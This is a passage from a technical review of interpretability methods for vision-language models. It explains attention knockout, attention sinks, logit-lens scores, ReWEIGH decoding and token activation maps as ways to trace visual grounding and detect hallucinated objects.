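In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues traced the indirect route in more detail. They used attention knockout, which prevents one group of tokens from attending to another in chosen layers. For each layer, they blocked this attention in a window of nine layers around it and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer. A fall from 0.80 to 0.40, for example, is a change of −50 per cent. They used six types of question about photographs, with an average of about 920 examples per type, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly.

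In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking attention from the final position to the image had little effect on most types of question. Blocking attention from the final position to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30 per cent, mainly in the middle layers. Preventing the question's tokens from attending to the image had the largest effect, lowering the probability by about 60 per cent on average in the first few layers. A smaller drop followed around layer 10, averaging about 21 per cent for four of the six question types.

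The researchers then separated the patches showing the relevant objects from the rest of the image. The rest of the image accounted for most of the early drop, and the objects' patches accounted for most of the later drop. They concluded that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image and then details of those objects. In the middle layers, the final position gets most of its visual information from the question's tokens.

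Attention weights are an unreliable way to separate image information from text information, because the hidden state of a question token can contain image information once the token has attended to the image. When the answer position attends to the word "dog" in the question, it may be retrieving what the dog in the photograph looks like, but attention scores count this as attention to text. The same could happen with words in the generated prefix, so a high PAS may partly reflect visual information in the hidden states of earlier words.

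The knockout results seem to conflict with the fruit task, where preventing a single position from attending to the image caused many errors. Differences in method may explain much of the conflict. Gupta and colleagues blocked all layers at once, whereas *Cross-modal Information Flow* blocked nine at a time, so the model could still retrieve the same information in the others. The questions also differed. Many in the knockout study named the object or listed the possible answers, so the question's tokens could gather the relevant details in advance. A request to describe an image does not name its objects, so the direct route may matter more there, but neither experiment tested free descriptions.

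### Image tokens that attract attention without being read

Even when a model attends directly to an image token, it may get very little information from it. Some tokens, called attention sinks, draw much attention whatever the question but carry no relevant content. Language models generally have one near the beginning of the text, and in many VLMs some image tokens are also sinks.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for attention sinks in ten models from four families. They used V*, a set of questions about small objects whose locations are known. An image token counted as a sink if it lay outside the object's box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. In seven of the models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image at the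 layer where they were strongest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens out of roughly 3,300 received 66 per cent. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks almost unchanged.

The share of attention that goes to sinks seems to depend more on the language model than on the vision encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 respectively. Sinks received 2 per cent of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B.

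To find out what makes an image token a sink, the researchers compared six possible detectors. Three used the length of a vector: the token's hidden state, its value or its key. Another measured how much the token's match with the queries varied across the words of the question. The remaining two compared the direction of the token's key with that of the text-sink, the text token that receives the most attention. The centred version of this comparison subtracts the average image key from both keys before taking the cosine of the angle between them:

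centred cosine = cos(key of image token − mean image key, key of text-sink − mean image key)

The table shows how well each detector separated sinks from other image tokens in the seven models with sinks. These AUROCs do not measure hallucination.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Long hidden state | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Short value | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Short key | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Little variation across queries | 0.78 | 0.65 |
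| Cosine with text-sink key | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Centred cosine with text-sink key | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Only the centred cosine worked in every model. So a visual sink is an image token whose key has the same direction as the text sink's key, and it attracts queries for the same reason the text sink does.

The researchers confirmed this by editing keys in four models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text-sink direction from the sinks' keys cut the sinks' share of attention within the image from 68 per cent to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66 per cent. When the researchers gave eight randomly chosen image tokens a copy of the text-sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image. The experiment used only 20 pictures, but the effects are large enough to leave little doubt about the mechanism.

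They then tested how the models answer without the sinks. At each layer, they moved the sinks' keys along the text-sink direction to the median of the image keys, leaving all queries and values unchanged. In the same four models, the attention went back to the text-sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21. The object in question received no more attention than before. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the models gave the same answer to 94 to 99 per cent of the questions.

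The change was small because a token contributes its weight multiplied by its value, and the sinks' values were less than a tenth as long as those of a typical image token. If an ordinary token has a value of length 1, a sink with a weight of 0.20 and a value of length 0.1 contributes 0.02, which is less than an ordinary token with a weight of 0.03 contributes. In the four models, sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output, measured by length.

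Gemma-4, a family of models from Google, is an exception. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, so the question tokens often cannot attend to the text-sink and attend to image tokens instead. These image tokens have values of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, and editing their keys sometimes changed the model's output considerably. The edit also lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on V* by seven points, although restricting it to the upper three quarters of the layers recovered most of the loss. Whether a heavily attended token can be safely ignored therefore depends on the model.

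### What sinks do to a summed score

A high SVAR total may therefore include a lot of attention that retrieves almost no visual information. The key edit shows this, since moving attention from the image to the text-sink lowered the image's total share but left the answers nearly the same. Because SVAR can fall this much without a corresponding change in the output, it does not measure how much the image contributed.

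SVAR may still be useful for detecting hallucinations. If the sinks took the same amount of attention for every word, they would raise all the scores equally and leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Subtracting the average, as Gupta and colleagues did, would then remove the excess. The sinks are a problem if the amount varies from word to word. A head with nothing useful to retrieve may send its attention to sinks, and if some of these are image tokens, the image total could rise for a word that takes nothing from the picture.

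Sinks and useful attention do seem to compete. In every model with sinks, heads that gave more of their image attention to sinks gave less to the object in question. But Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured attention from the words of the question, not of a description, so their results don't show how much the sinks' share varies between "frisbee" and "toothbrush". Later steps seemed insensitive to the sinks. The next-word probabilities of two models barely changed when the edit was active throughout chains of reasoning of up to 192 tokens.

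Limiting the sum to the middle layers only partly avoids sinks. In the Qwen3-based models that have them, sinks appear around halfway through the layers and persist almost to the last. Pixtral-12B has one at nearly every layer. Leaving out the most-attended image tokens is also unreliable, because some of them may show the object. In InternVL3-8B, which has few sinks, 85 per cent of the tokens above the 100-times threshold lay inside the object's box.

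Even attention to the right object is an imperfect measure of that object's influence. Zhang, Martin and colleagues also redistributed the sinks' attention over the rest of the image. This raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B but did not improve accuracy.

### Masking the most-attended tokens

Attention weights do contain some useful information about the image. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, tested this by masking image tokens. Their score is closely related to SVAR, but adds up attention to the image at a single layer. For each word of an answer, they masked the 10 per cent of image tokens with the highest attention-based scores and recalculated the word's probability. For comparison, they masked the same number of tokens at random.

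They did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. They averaged the word probabilities over each answer and measured how well this average predicted whether the answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.687 with the full image, 0.629 with random tokens masked and 0.569 with the tokens ranked highest by attention masked. Masking by attention lowered the AUROC about twice as much as masking at random, so the ranking seems to identify image tokens that matter more to the model than most others.

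This is compatible with the findings on sinks. The test masked a tenth of the image tokens, far more than the handful that typically act as sinks, so most of the masked tokens would have been ordinary. Qwen2.5-VL is also built on Qwen2.5, the language model that produced hardly any sinks in InternVL3-8B. The test may therefore have used a model in which attention is unusually easy to interpret, and repeating it with Qwen3-VL would help check this.

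Hoche and colleagues also report the test for only one model and one dataset. With 500 test questions, chance alone can move an AUROC by around 0.05, although the comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because all three conditions use the same questions. The researchers also acknowledge that masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Their measure is indirect, since it tracks how well probabilities predict correct answers rather than how far the probability of a particular word falls.

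The test supports using attention to rank image tokens against one another, but not to compare the image's total with the text's, because it masked no text and did not check whether words with higher image totals depended more on the image. Hoche and colleagues combined attention with the change in next-word probabilities when the image is removed, and the best balance varied. Their tuning gave attention no weight for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA-RAD, but used only attention for Qwen3.5-2B on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. An attention weight does not show whether the value it retrieves makes a particular word more likely, so some methods also weight attention by the gradient of the word's score.

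## Can the object be read from the model's image tokens?

An attention weight shows how strongly a word draws on an image token, but not what that token represents. Other methods therefore examine the hidden states of the image tokens. If one of these states represents a frisbee, the model has some visual basis for writing "frisbee". These states normally contain nothing from the prompt or the prefix, so researchers can use them to study the visual evidence alone.

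### Reading an image token as words

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for text-only language models in 2020. It applies the model's output layer, which normally processes only final hidden states, to an intermediate hidden state to get a distribution over words. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues applied the logit lens to image tokens in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024).

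The calculation starts with the hidden state h of one image token at one layer. The output layer has a vector w for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of h with each vector gives that vocabulary token a score. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

score(word) = w_word · h

p(word) = e^score(word) / Σ e^score(v), summed over every v in the vocabulary

Suppose a photograph shows a dog leaping for a frisbee above a lawn, and the model has only three image tokens and three words. The table gives invented scores at one layer and the resulting probabilities.

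| Image token over | "dog" | "frisbee" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | 4 → 0.91 | 1.5 → 0.07 | 0 → 0.02 |
| the disc | 0 → 0.01 | 4 → 0.72 | 3 → 0.27 |
| the lawn | 2 → 0.67 | 1 → 0.24 | 0 → 0.09 |

For the token over the disc, the exponentials add up to 1 + 54.6 + 20.1 = 75.7, so "frisbee" gets 54.6 / 75.7 = 0.72. There is no ball in the picture, but "ball" gets 0.27 because a disc in the air looks a little like one. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and most have a probability near zero at any given image token.

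### The highest probability anywhere in the image

Jiang and colleagues reduce these readings to one number per word, which they call its Internal Confidence:

Internal Confidence(word) = highest p(word) over all image tokens and all layers

The toy example has only one layer, so this is the largest value in each column: 0.91 for "dog", 0.72 for "frisbee" and 0.27 for "ball".

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B caption 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, then calculated Internal Confidence for all 80 object types labelled in the dataset. Objects in the picture generally scored higher than absent ones. This test is fairly easy because most absent objects are unrelated to the scene, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. A harder test used only objects that the models had mentioned. Internal Confidence still separated real from hallucinated objects better than the output probability of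 the object's name did, with an AUROC about 45 per cent higher for LLaVA and 50 per cent higher for InstructBLIP.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller advantage for Internal Confidence over output probability, using another 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. Internal Confidence raised the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.786 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.811 to 0.881 for InstructBLIP, a relative gain of about 9 per cent for each model. The two groups treated words made of several tokens differently, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

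Internal Confidence is a maximum over all image tokens and layers, so a single misleading value is enough to make an absent object look grounded. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 576 image tokens and 32 layers, it is the highest of 18,432 values. *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) shows a hallucinated object that scores high because of a region that does not contain it.

### Comparing hidden states

The logit lens compares an image token with a word vector that stays the same in every sentence. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) propose Contextual Lens, which instead uses hidden states from the model's middle layers that also reflect the surrounding text. They report better detection for actions and text in images, and good results for spatial relations and attribute comparisons. In these cases, the meaning depends on more than one vocabulary entry.

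Phukan and colleagues designed the method for whole sentences. Park and Li adapted it to individual objects by taking the highest cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and that of any image token:

Contextual Lens(word) = highest cos(h_image token, h_word) over all image tokens

GLSim, their own method, combines a local and a global similarity. For the local part, it uses the logit lens to find the 32 image tokens that give the word the highest probability, then averages their cosine similarity to the word's hidden state. The global part is the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and that of the last token of the prompt, which Park and Li treat as a summary of the scene:

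GLSim(word) = 0.6 × global similarity + 0.4 × local similarity

Two of their examples show why they use both global and local similarity. In a picture of a birthday party, the model mentioned a dining table that was not there. The global similarity was high because tables go with birthday cakes, but the local similarity was low because no region looked like a table. In another picture, the model mistook the leather seat of a motorcycle for a handbag. The local similarity was misleading, but the global similarity was low because a handbag did not fit the scene.

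On MSCOCO captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the local score alone reached an AUROC of 0.788, the global score alone 0.793 and the combination 0.837. When Park and Li selected the 32 image tokens by attention instead of with the logit lens, the local score's AUROC fell to 0.663, which fits the evidence that attention often goes to tokens with little relevant content.

The global score is harder to interpret as visual evidence because it uses the last prompt token, which has processed both the image and the request. When Park and Li replaced this token with the average over all image tokens, the global score's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.713, so the best version of the score relies on a state that already mixes image and text. The word's own hidden state, which both Contextual Lens and GLSim use, also contains information from the prefix. A high similarity can therefore come partly from the text, which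 is not possible with Internal Confidence.

Chen and colleagues tested all three methods on six models. The table gives the methods' AUROCs, with the entropy of the next-word distribution as a simple baseline.

| Model | Entropy | Internal Confidence | Contextual Lens | GLSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.734 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.835 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.823 | 0.828 |
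| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.658 | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.685 | 0.691 | 0.674 | 0.647 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.539 | 0.802 |

GLSim did best on four of the models, but on Qwen3-VL it did worse than entropy, which uses no image tokens. Contextual Lens was close to chance on Gemma-4. Results from LLaVA-1.5, the model researchers have used most, are therefore a poor guide to newer models. Qwen3-VL also injects image features at deeper layers, which might affect the readings, but the comparison does not test this.

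Chen and colleagues also found that, in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the Contextual Lens and GLSim scores correlate strongly with how early the word appears in the caption. Internal Confidence depends only on the image and the word, so moving the word within the caption would not change it.

### Compact attention and matching patches

A frisbee occupies one part of a picture, so a word that refers to it should draw mostly on that part. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) based two measures on this idea in *Beyond the Global Scores*. The attention dispersion score is high when a word's attention is scattered over the image. Cross-modal grounding consistency is high when the word's hidden state closely matches some of the image tokens.

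To compute the dispersion score at one layer, they average the attention over all heads and keep the 10 per cent of image tokens that receive the most. They group neighbouring tokens into regions and discard very small regions, which are likely to be attention sinks. The remaining regions receive a total attention of m. Outside the top 10 per cent, they calculate the entropy of the attention and scale it so that H is 0 if a single token receives all of it and about 1 if the attention is spread evenly:

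attention dispersion = (1 − m) × H

If the main regions receive 0.6 of the attention and H is 0.9, the score is 0.36. If they receive 0.1, the score rises to 0.81. The filter only partly removes the effect of sinks, because attention that goes to a discarded region is not available to the others. A strong sink therefore lowers m and makes the word's attention look more scattered.

The consistency score is simpler. It averages the cosine similarities between the word's hidden state and the 5 per cent of image tokens most similar to it, using the same layer for both. This resembles GLSim's local score, except that GLSim selects the tokens with the logit lens.

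Nguyen and colleagues calculated both scores at every layer and trained a classifier on them. They used captions of 4,000 MSCOCO photographs, 90 per cent for training and the rest for testing, and had GPT-4o label the hallucinated objects. Their best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, compared with 0.85, 0.89 and 0.89 for Internal Confidence. However, the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which Internal Confidence did not.

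They also trained classifiers on each score alone to see what it contributes. For LLaVA, dispersion alone gave 0.86, consistency alone 0.84, and the two together 0.92, which does not match the 0.88 in their main comparison. For Qwen2.5-VL, each score alone gave 0.93 and the two together 0.95, so the second score added little.

The comparison with SVAR, which sums attention to the image in the middle layers, is also inconsistent. SVAR has an AUROC of 0.75 for LLaVA in the main results but 0.85 in a supplementary test, where adding both new scores raised the AUROC to 0.89. Measuring the spread of attention as well as its total may therefore help less than the main results suggest.

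Much of the accuracy comes from combining layers. In LLaVA, consistency scores from any one group of layers gave an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.77, while all layers together gave 0.84. The classifier seems to rely on how the scores change from layer to layer, a pattern that is harder to interpret as grounding than a single measure of compactness or similarity.

The detector performed worse on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.75 and the F1 score for hallucinations was 0.41. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Hallucinations made up only 217 of the 3,556 answers, which partly explains the low F1 but not the lower AUROC. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of only 0.12.

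The format of the questions may explain part of it. Nguyen and colleagues took the dispersion score from the answer "Yes" and the consistency score from the object's name in the question. That name appears at nearly the same point in every question, whether or not the picture contains the object. In captions, by contrast, real and hallucinated objects tend to appear in different places and contexts, and a trained classifier can use those differences even if they have little to do with the image.

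### Traces of objects that are not there

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the low similarities that hallucinations come mainly from language priors, not from failures of the vision encoder. But a poor match between a word and the image tokens shows only that the measure detected little visual support for the word, not that the word came from the text.

*ROT* (2026) offers a counterexample. In descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, it compares the hidden states of words with two vectors, one summarising the image context and the other the text context. The hidden states of hallucinated words moved away from both, although one might expect them to be unusually close to the text context if the words came from the text. *ROT* treats this as refuting the language-prior explanation, which goes too far, because a prefix can make "fork" likely without making the hidden state for "fork" resemble an average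 of the earlier words. The result does show that low similarity to the image is not enough to identify the text as the source.

The causes may also differ from one hallucination to another. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and hallucinated objects received equally strong attention in the middle and late layers. Applying the logit lens to the most-attended regions revealed the names of real objects but not of hallucinated ones. Masking a region that resembled the hallucinated object sometimes removed the mention. In other cases the mention persisted, which the researchers attribute to objects that often occur together.

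Jiang and colleagues tested the image tokens more directly by editing them. They ran the name of an object through the language model to get a text vector t, then subtracted a multiple of t from every image token k whose dot product with t was positive:

k′ = k − α × (k · t / |t|²) × t

With α = 1, this removes exactly the component of k in the direction of t. The edit removed 86.0 per cent of the objects LLaVA hallucinated but only 6.9 per cent of those it named correctly. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3 and 16.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues infer that hallucinated objects are easier to erase because the image tokens represent them more weakly.

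The experiment shows that changes to the image tokens can override a hallucination, but not that the original tokens caused it. For LLaVA, Jiang and colleagues set α to 3.5. If an image token originally had a component of 1 in the direction of "ball", the edit changed it to −2.5, which may count as evidence against a ball. The edit could therefore remove a mention that came entirely from the text.

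### Why probabilities do not pool across the image

A single maximum discards most of the image. One alternative is to add or average the probabilities over all image tokens, as Hasanebrahimi and colleagues do in one part of VisER. But Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) point out in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* that the same probability can mean different things at different image tokens, because the distribution is sharply concentrated at some and nearly flat at others.

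In the toy example, doubling all three scores at the token over the disc gives 0, 8 and 6. The probability of "frisbee" rises from 0.72 to 0.88, and that of "ball" falls from 0.27 to 0.12. An average over the image would therefore change, even though the order of the words stays the same at every image token.

To measure the size of this effect, Jeong and colleagues recorded the probability of the tenth-ranked vocabulary token at every image token in 500 photographs. They divided the 90th percentile of these probabilities by the 10th. The median ratio was 13.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Putting the scores at every image token on a common scale reduced the ratios only to 11.0 and 4.2, so the shapes of the distributions must differ too.

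ReWEIGH, their method, uses ranks instead. At each image token it takes the reciprocal of the word's rank, and it averages these values over the whole image:

evidence(word) = average of 1 / rank(word) over all image tokens

In the toy example, "dog" ranks first, third and first, which gives (1 + 1/3 + 1) / 3 = 0.78. "Frisbee" gets 0.67 and "ball" 0.39. Changing the scores at an image token without changing their order leaves these values the same. High ranks count the most, since moving from second to first adds 0.5 to the sum and moving from 200th to 100th adds only 0.005.

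Ranks discard information as well as noise. If "frisbee" scores slightly higher than "ball" at one image token and much higher at another, both tokens count the same.

### A reference level for each word

Even with ranks, the same value can be high for one word and low for another. If "person" typically scores 0.010 and "frisbee" 0.002, a value of 0.004 is weak evidence for a person but strong evidence for a frisbee. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 66 per cent of the variation in the evidence values came from differences between vocabulary tokens and 34 per cent from differences between images.

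ReWEIGH therefore compares each word's evidence with that word's own reference level. To find these levels, Jeong and colleagues had the model describe 500 MSCOCO photographs. Whenever a token was among the plausible next tokens, they recorded its evidence value for that photograph. The token's reference level is the median of these values. This requires no labels, because the reference level describes how much evidence a word usually has, not whether the word was correct.

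On 4,969 other photographs, using a separate reference for each token instead of one for the whole vocabulary reduced the error in predicting a token's typical evidence by 92 per cent for LLaVA and 91 per cent for Qwen. The original assignment of references to tokens also did better than all 1,000 random reassignments.

While the model writes, ReWEIGH lowers the score of any plausible next token whose evidence is below its reference:

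penalty = β × (reference − evidence) / typical evidence, kept between 0 and β

The typical evidence, a median over the whole vocabulary, is about 0.003 for LLaVA. With an evidence value of 0.004, "frisbee" would be above its reference and get no penalty. "Person" would get the full penalty, β = 1.1 for LLaVA, which cuts its odds against an unpenalised word by two thirds. Tokens with unstable references are exempt, though removing this exemption made little difference to the results.

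Jeong and colleagues measured hallucinations with CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with those in the photograph. The table shows the percentage of object mentions that were false, the percentage of captions with at least one false object, and an F1 score that combines accuracy with the share of real objects the model named. Each cell gives the value without ReWEIGH, then with it.

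| Model | False mentions | Captions with a false object | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.6 → 12.7 | 52.6 → 44.8 | 80.7 → 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.6 → 7.5 | 31.6 → 25.4 | 70.8 → 71.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 14.0 → 12.5 | 49.6 → 46.0 | 79.0 → 79.8 |

Hallucinations fell without a loss in F1, so the models weren't just naming fewer objects. Both hallucination measures fell in all 11 models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. Other methods sometimes reduced hallucinations further, but their captions left out more real objects. On Qwen2.5-VL, for example, OPERA, which penalises certain attention patterns, cut the share of captions with a false object to 20.2 per cent, but its F1 fell to 63.8.

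Further tests on LLaVA show that each word needs its own reference. With a single reference for all words, 58.4 per cent of captions contained a false object, which is worse than with no intervention. When ReWEIGH used evidence from an unrelated photograph, the figure was 50.2 per cent, so about a third of the original improvement remained. Some of the benefit must therefore come from penalising certain words regardless of the image, though most of it depends on the image.

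Jeong and colleagues found that probabilities separated real from hallucinated objects better than ranks did. Probabilities had an AUROC of 0.718 for LLaVA and 0.634 for Qwen, while ranks, used without the individual references, had 0.679 and 0.619. In the complete decoding method, however, ranks worked better. When ReWEIGH used ranks, 44.8 per cent of LLaVA's captions contained a false object, compared with 50.0 per cent when it used probabilities. Jeong and colleagues conclude that detection accuracy alone does not identify the best signal for correcting a model as it writes.

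### Limits of reading image tokens

All logit-lens methods apply the output layer to states it was not trained to read. Jiang and colleagues note that training does not directly push image tokens towards the words for the objects they show. An image token may therefore represent a frisbee in a form that later layers can use but the output layer cannot translate into "frisbee". This makes a low score for "frisbee" weak evidence that the information is missing. Even when the score is high, the model may not have used the information.

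Many object names also consist of several vocabulary tokens. Internal Confidence uses the highest value among them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can add noise when different words share a token. If a model splits "toothbrush" into "tooth" and "brush", a hairbrush in the image could give "toothbrush" a high score. Chen and colleagues score only the first token, which avoids this error, but "tooth" could also begin "toothpaste".

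Objects that look alike or often appear together can raise each other's scores. The ball in the toy example and the leather seat mistaken for a handbag are cases of visual similarity. Image tokens can also reflect associations from training, so a bathroom sink may raise the score for "toothbrush" before the model generates any text.

An image token also carries information from outside its own patch. The vision encoder combines information from across the picture, and the language model's layers let each image token attend to earlier ones. The token over the lawn may favour "dog" because there is a dog nearby. In LLaVA-1.5, much of the information stays close to the object. When Jiang and colleagues used the readings to outline the main object in ImageNet photographs, the outlines overlapped with the labelled regions by 54 per cent on average, compared with 39 per cent for outlines based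 on the model's attention. InstructBLIP's image tokens do not correspond to fixed places in the picture, yet Internal Confidence detected hallucinations better in InstructBLIP than in any other model Chen and colleagues tested. An image token can therefore be evidence that the model has represented an object without showing where the object is.

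## Which part of the image supports a given word?

Arranging a word's logit-lens scores by image-token position gives a map of the picture. The map should show which part of the picture supports the word, but it often highlights other objects too. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a caption by Qwen2-VL-2B mentions a plate and then a fork. The map for "fork" also highlights areas from the map for "plate".

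This is context interference, in which the image map for a later word contains traces of earlier words. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in which the map for "rider" tends to spread onto the horse. To check how common the problem is, Li and colleagues paired words at random and compared their maps. More closely related words had more similar maps, but the correlation between relatedness and the distance between the maps was only −0.16, compared with −0.36 when they paired the most closely related words.

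### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

Token Activation Map (TAM), the method Li and colleagues propose, starts with a raw map. This is the word's logit-lens score at every image token, calculated from the final hidden state h, with negative values set to zero:

raw map(word) = max(0, w_word · h), at every image token

It then combines the raw maps of all the tokens in the prompt and the generated prefix into a context map, a weighted average in which related tokens count more:

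context map = Σ r_k × raw map(k) / Σ r_k, over all earlier tokens k

The weight r_k is the score that the word being explained gets at the hidden state of the earlier token k. If k is the same token as the word, its weight is set to zero so that an earlier mention of "fork" does not erase a later one.

The context map may be much brighter or dimmer than the word's own map. TAM therefore multiplies it by the number s that brings the two as close together as possible, measured by the sum of squared differences. The solution is

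s = Σ (raw map × context map) / Σ (context map)²

where both sums run over the image tokens. TAM subtracts s times the context map, filters the result and sets negative values to zero.

The following example uses invented scores for three patches, with "plate" as the only earlier word. Here s is 27/41, or 0.66.

| Patch over | "fork", raw | "plate", raw | "plate" × 0.66 | "fork" after subtraction |
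|---|---|---|---|---|
| the plate | 3 | 6 | 3.95 | 0 |
| the fork | 4 | 2 | 1.32 | 2.68 |
| the tablecloth | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The filter reduces isolated bright patches, which are common in these maps. It sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and averages them, giving the median the most weight, so a single extreme value has little effect.

Li and colleagues attribute the overlap to "plate" already being in the context when the model writes "fork". The formula for the raw map does not support this explanation, because the map depends only on the image tokens and the word's own vector. When the image tokens come before the text, no later word can change them, so the raw map for "fork" would cover the plate even if the model had never written "plate". More probably, the image tokens over the plate favour tableware words in general.

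TAM subtracts the map for "plate" from the map for "fork" only if "plate" comes first. The raw map for "fork" is the same in "a plate and a fork" as in "a fork and a plate", but the maps after subtraction generally differ.

### Several grids and different weights

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes both the raw map and the subtraction in a combined method called ERCR.

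An object rarely fits the grid of patches exactly, so its evidence may be scattered over several image tokens. Evidence Recomposition addresses this by giving the model the image at full size, at 75 per cent and at 50 per cent, which moves the borders between patches. It computes a map for the same word at each size, brings the maps to a common scale and averages them. Averaging dims any bright spot that appears at only one size.

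Predictive Context Residualization replaces TAM's weights. For each earlier token, it compares the 50 most likely next tokens at that position with the 50 most likely at the position of the word being explained. The less the two lists overlap, the more weight the earlier token gets. TAM instead gives related tokens the most weight. Liang and colleagues argue that the map of a closely related word may contain evidence for the word being explained, whereas the map of an unrelated word is more likely to contain only interference.

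Both groups evaluate their maps with the same measures. Obj-IoU applies an automatic threshold to an object word's map and compares the bright area with a human-drawn outline of the object. The score is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For function words such as "the" and "is", which should not highlight any part of the picture, Func-IoU is the share of the picture that stays below a threshold. A method that produces almost empty maps does well on function words, and one such method scored 99.5 per cent on them but 1.3 per cent on objects. Li and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean of the two scores, F1-IoU, as their main result.

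The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL-2B on captions of MSCOCO photographs, in per cent.

| Method | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Subtraction without filter | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| Filter without subtraction | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Filter, all earlier tokens weighted equally | 27.8 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| TAM: filter, related tokens weighted more | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
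| Filter, unrelated tokens weighted more | 27.1 | 91.4 | 41.8 |
| ERCR: as above, with three image sizes | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

TAM improves on the raw map by 9.0 points in F1-IoU. Across seven models, the gain on these captions ranges from 5.5 to 11.0 points. ERCR adds another 5.4 points for Qwen2-VL-2B and increases the time per caption from 1.61 to 1.93 seconds.

Most of ERCR's gain over TAM in this model comes from function words. The score for objects rises by only 2.0 points, compared with 23.1 for function words. Obj-IoU improves more in InternVL2.5-2B, rising from 21.4 to 30.6.

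Object scores are nearly the same for all three weighting schemes, with equal weights slightly ahead. This also casts doubt on the original explanation of the fork, because if "plate" were the main source of the unwanted brightness, giving related words more weight should produce better object maps. For objects, the subtraction seems to work mostly by removing a pattern that many words' maps share.

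### When subtraction removes real evidence

Two words can refer to the same part of a picture, as when a caption mentions a dog and later calls it a puppy. Suppose the raw scores for "dog" are 6 on the animal and 1 on each of two background patches, and those for "puppy" are 5, 1 and 1. The best value of s is 32/38, or about 0.84. Subtracting s times the "dog" scores from the "puppy" scores leaves −0.05 on the animal and 0.16 on each background patch. Once negative values are set to zero, the map for "puppy" covers only the background.

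TAM's exception for identical tokens does not apply here, because "dog" and "puppy" are different tokens. ERCR's weights should reduce the problem when the model's predictions at the two positions are similar, but they don't account for where the maps overlap. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a context map can contain useful evidence when an earlier word and the current one share a region.

They also measured how much their subtraction removes, using 479 object words with known outlines. It kept 42 per cent of the map's total inside the outline and 17 per cent of the total outside it. This makes the ratio of inside to outside about two and a half times as high, but it also removes more than half of the apparent evidence on the object. Some of what was removed may have been interference, since a pattern common to many words can cover the object too, but this measurement cannot separate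 interference from real evidence for the word.

A faint map after subtraction is poor evidence that a word lacked visual support, because an earlier word may already have accounted for the same region. These maps are better for comparing how strongly different parts of the image support one word than for comparing how much visual support different words have.

### Why a match with the object's outline is not enough

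Li and colleagues distinguish plausibility, which is how well a map matches what a person would expect, from faithfulness, which is how well it matches the way the model arrived at the word. Their scores measure plausibility. If a model writes "frisbee" because it recognises a leaping dog, a faithful map should highlight the dog, and its Obj-IoU would be low. A map that highlights the frisbee would score well but give the wrong explanation.

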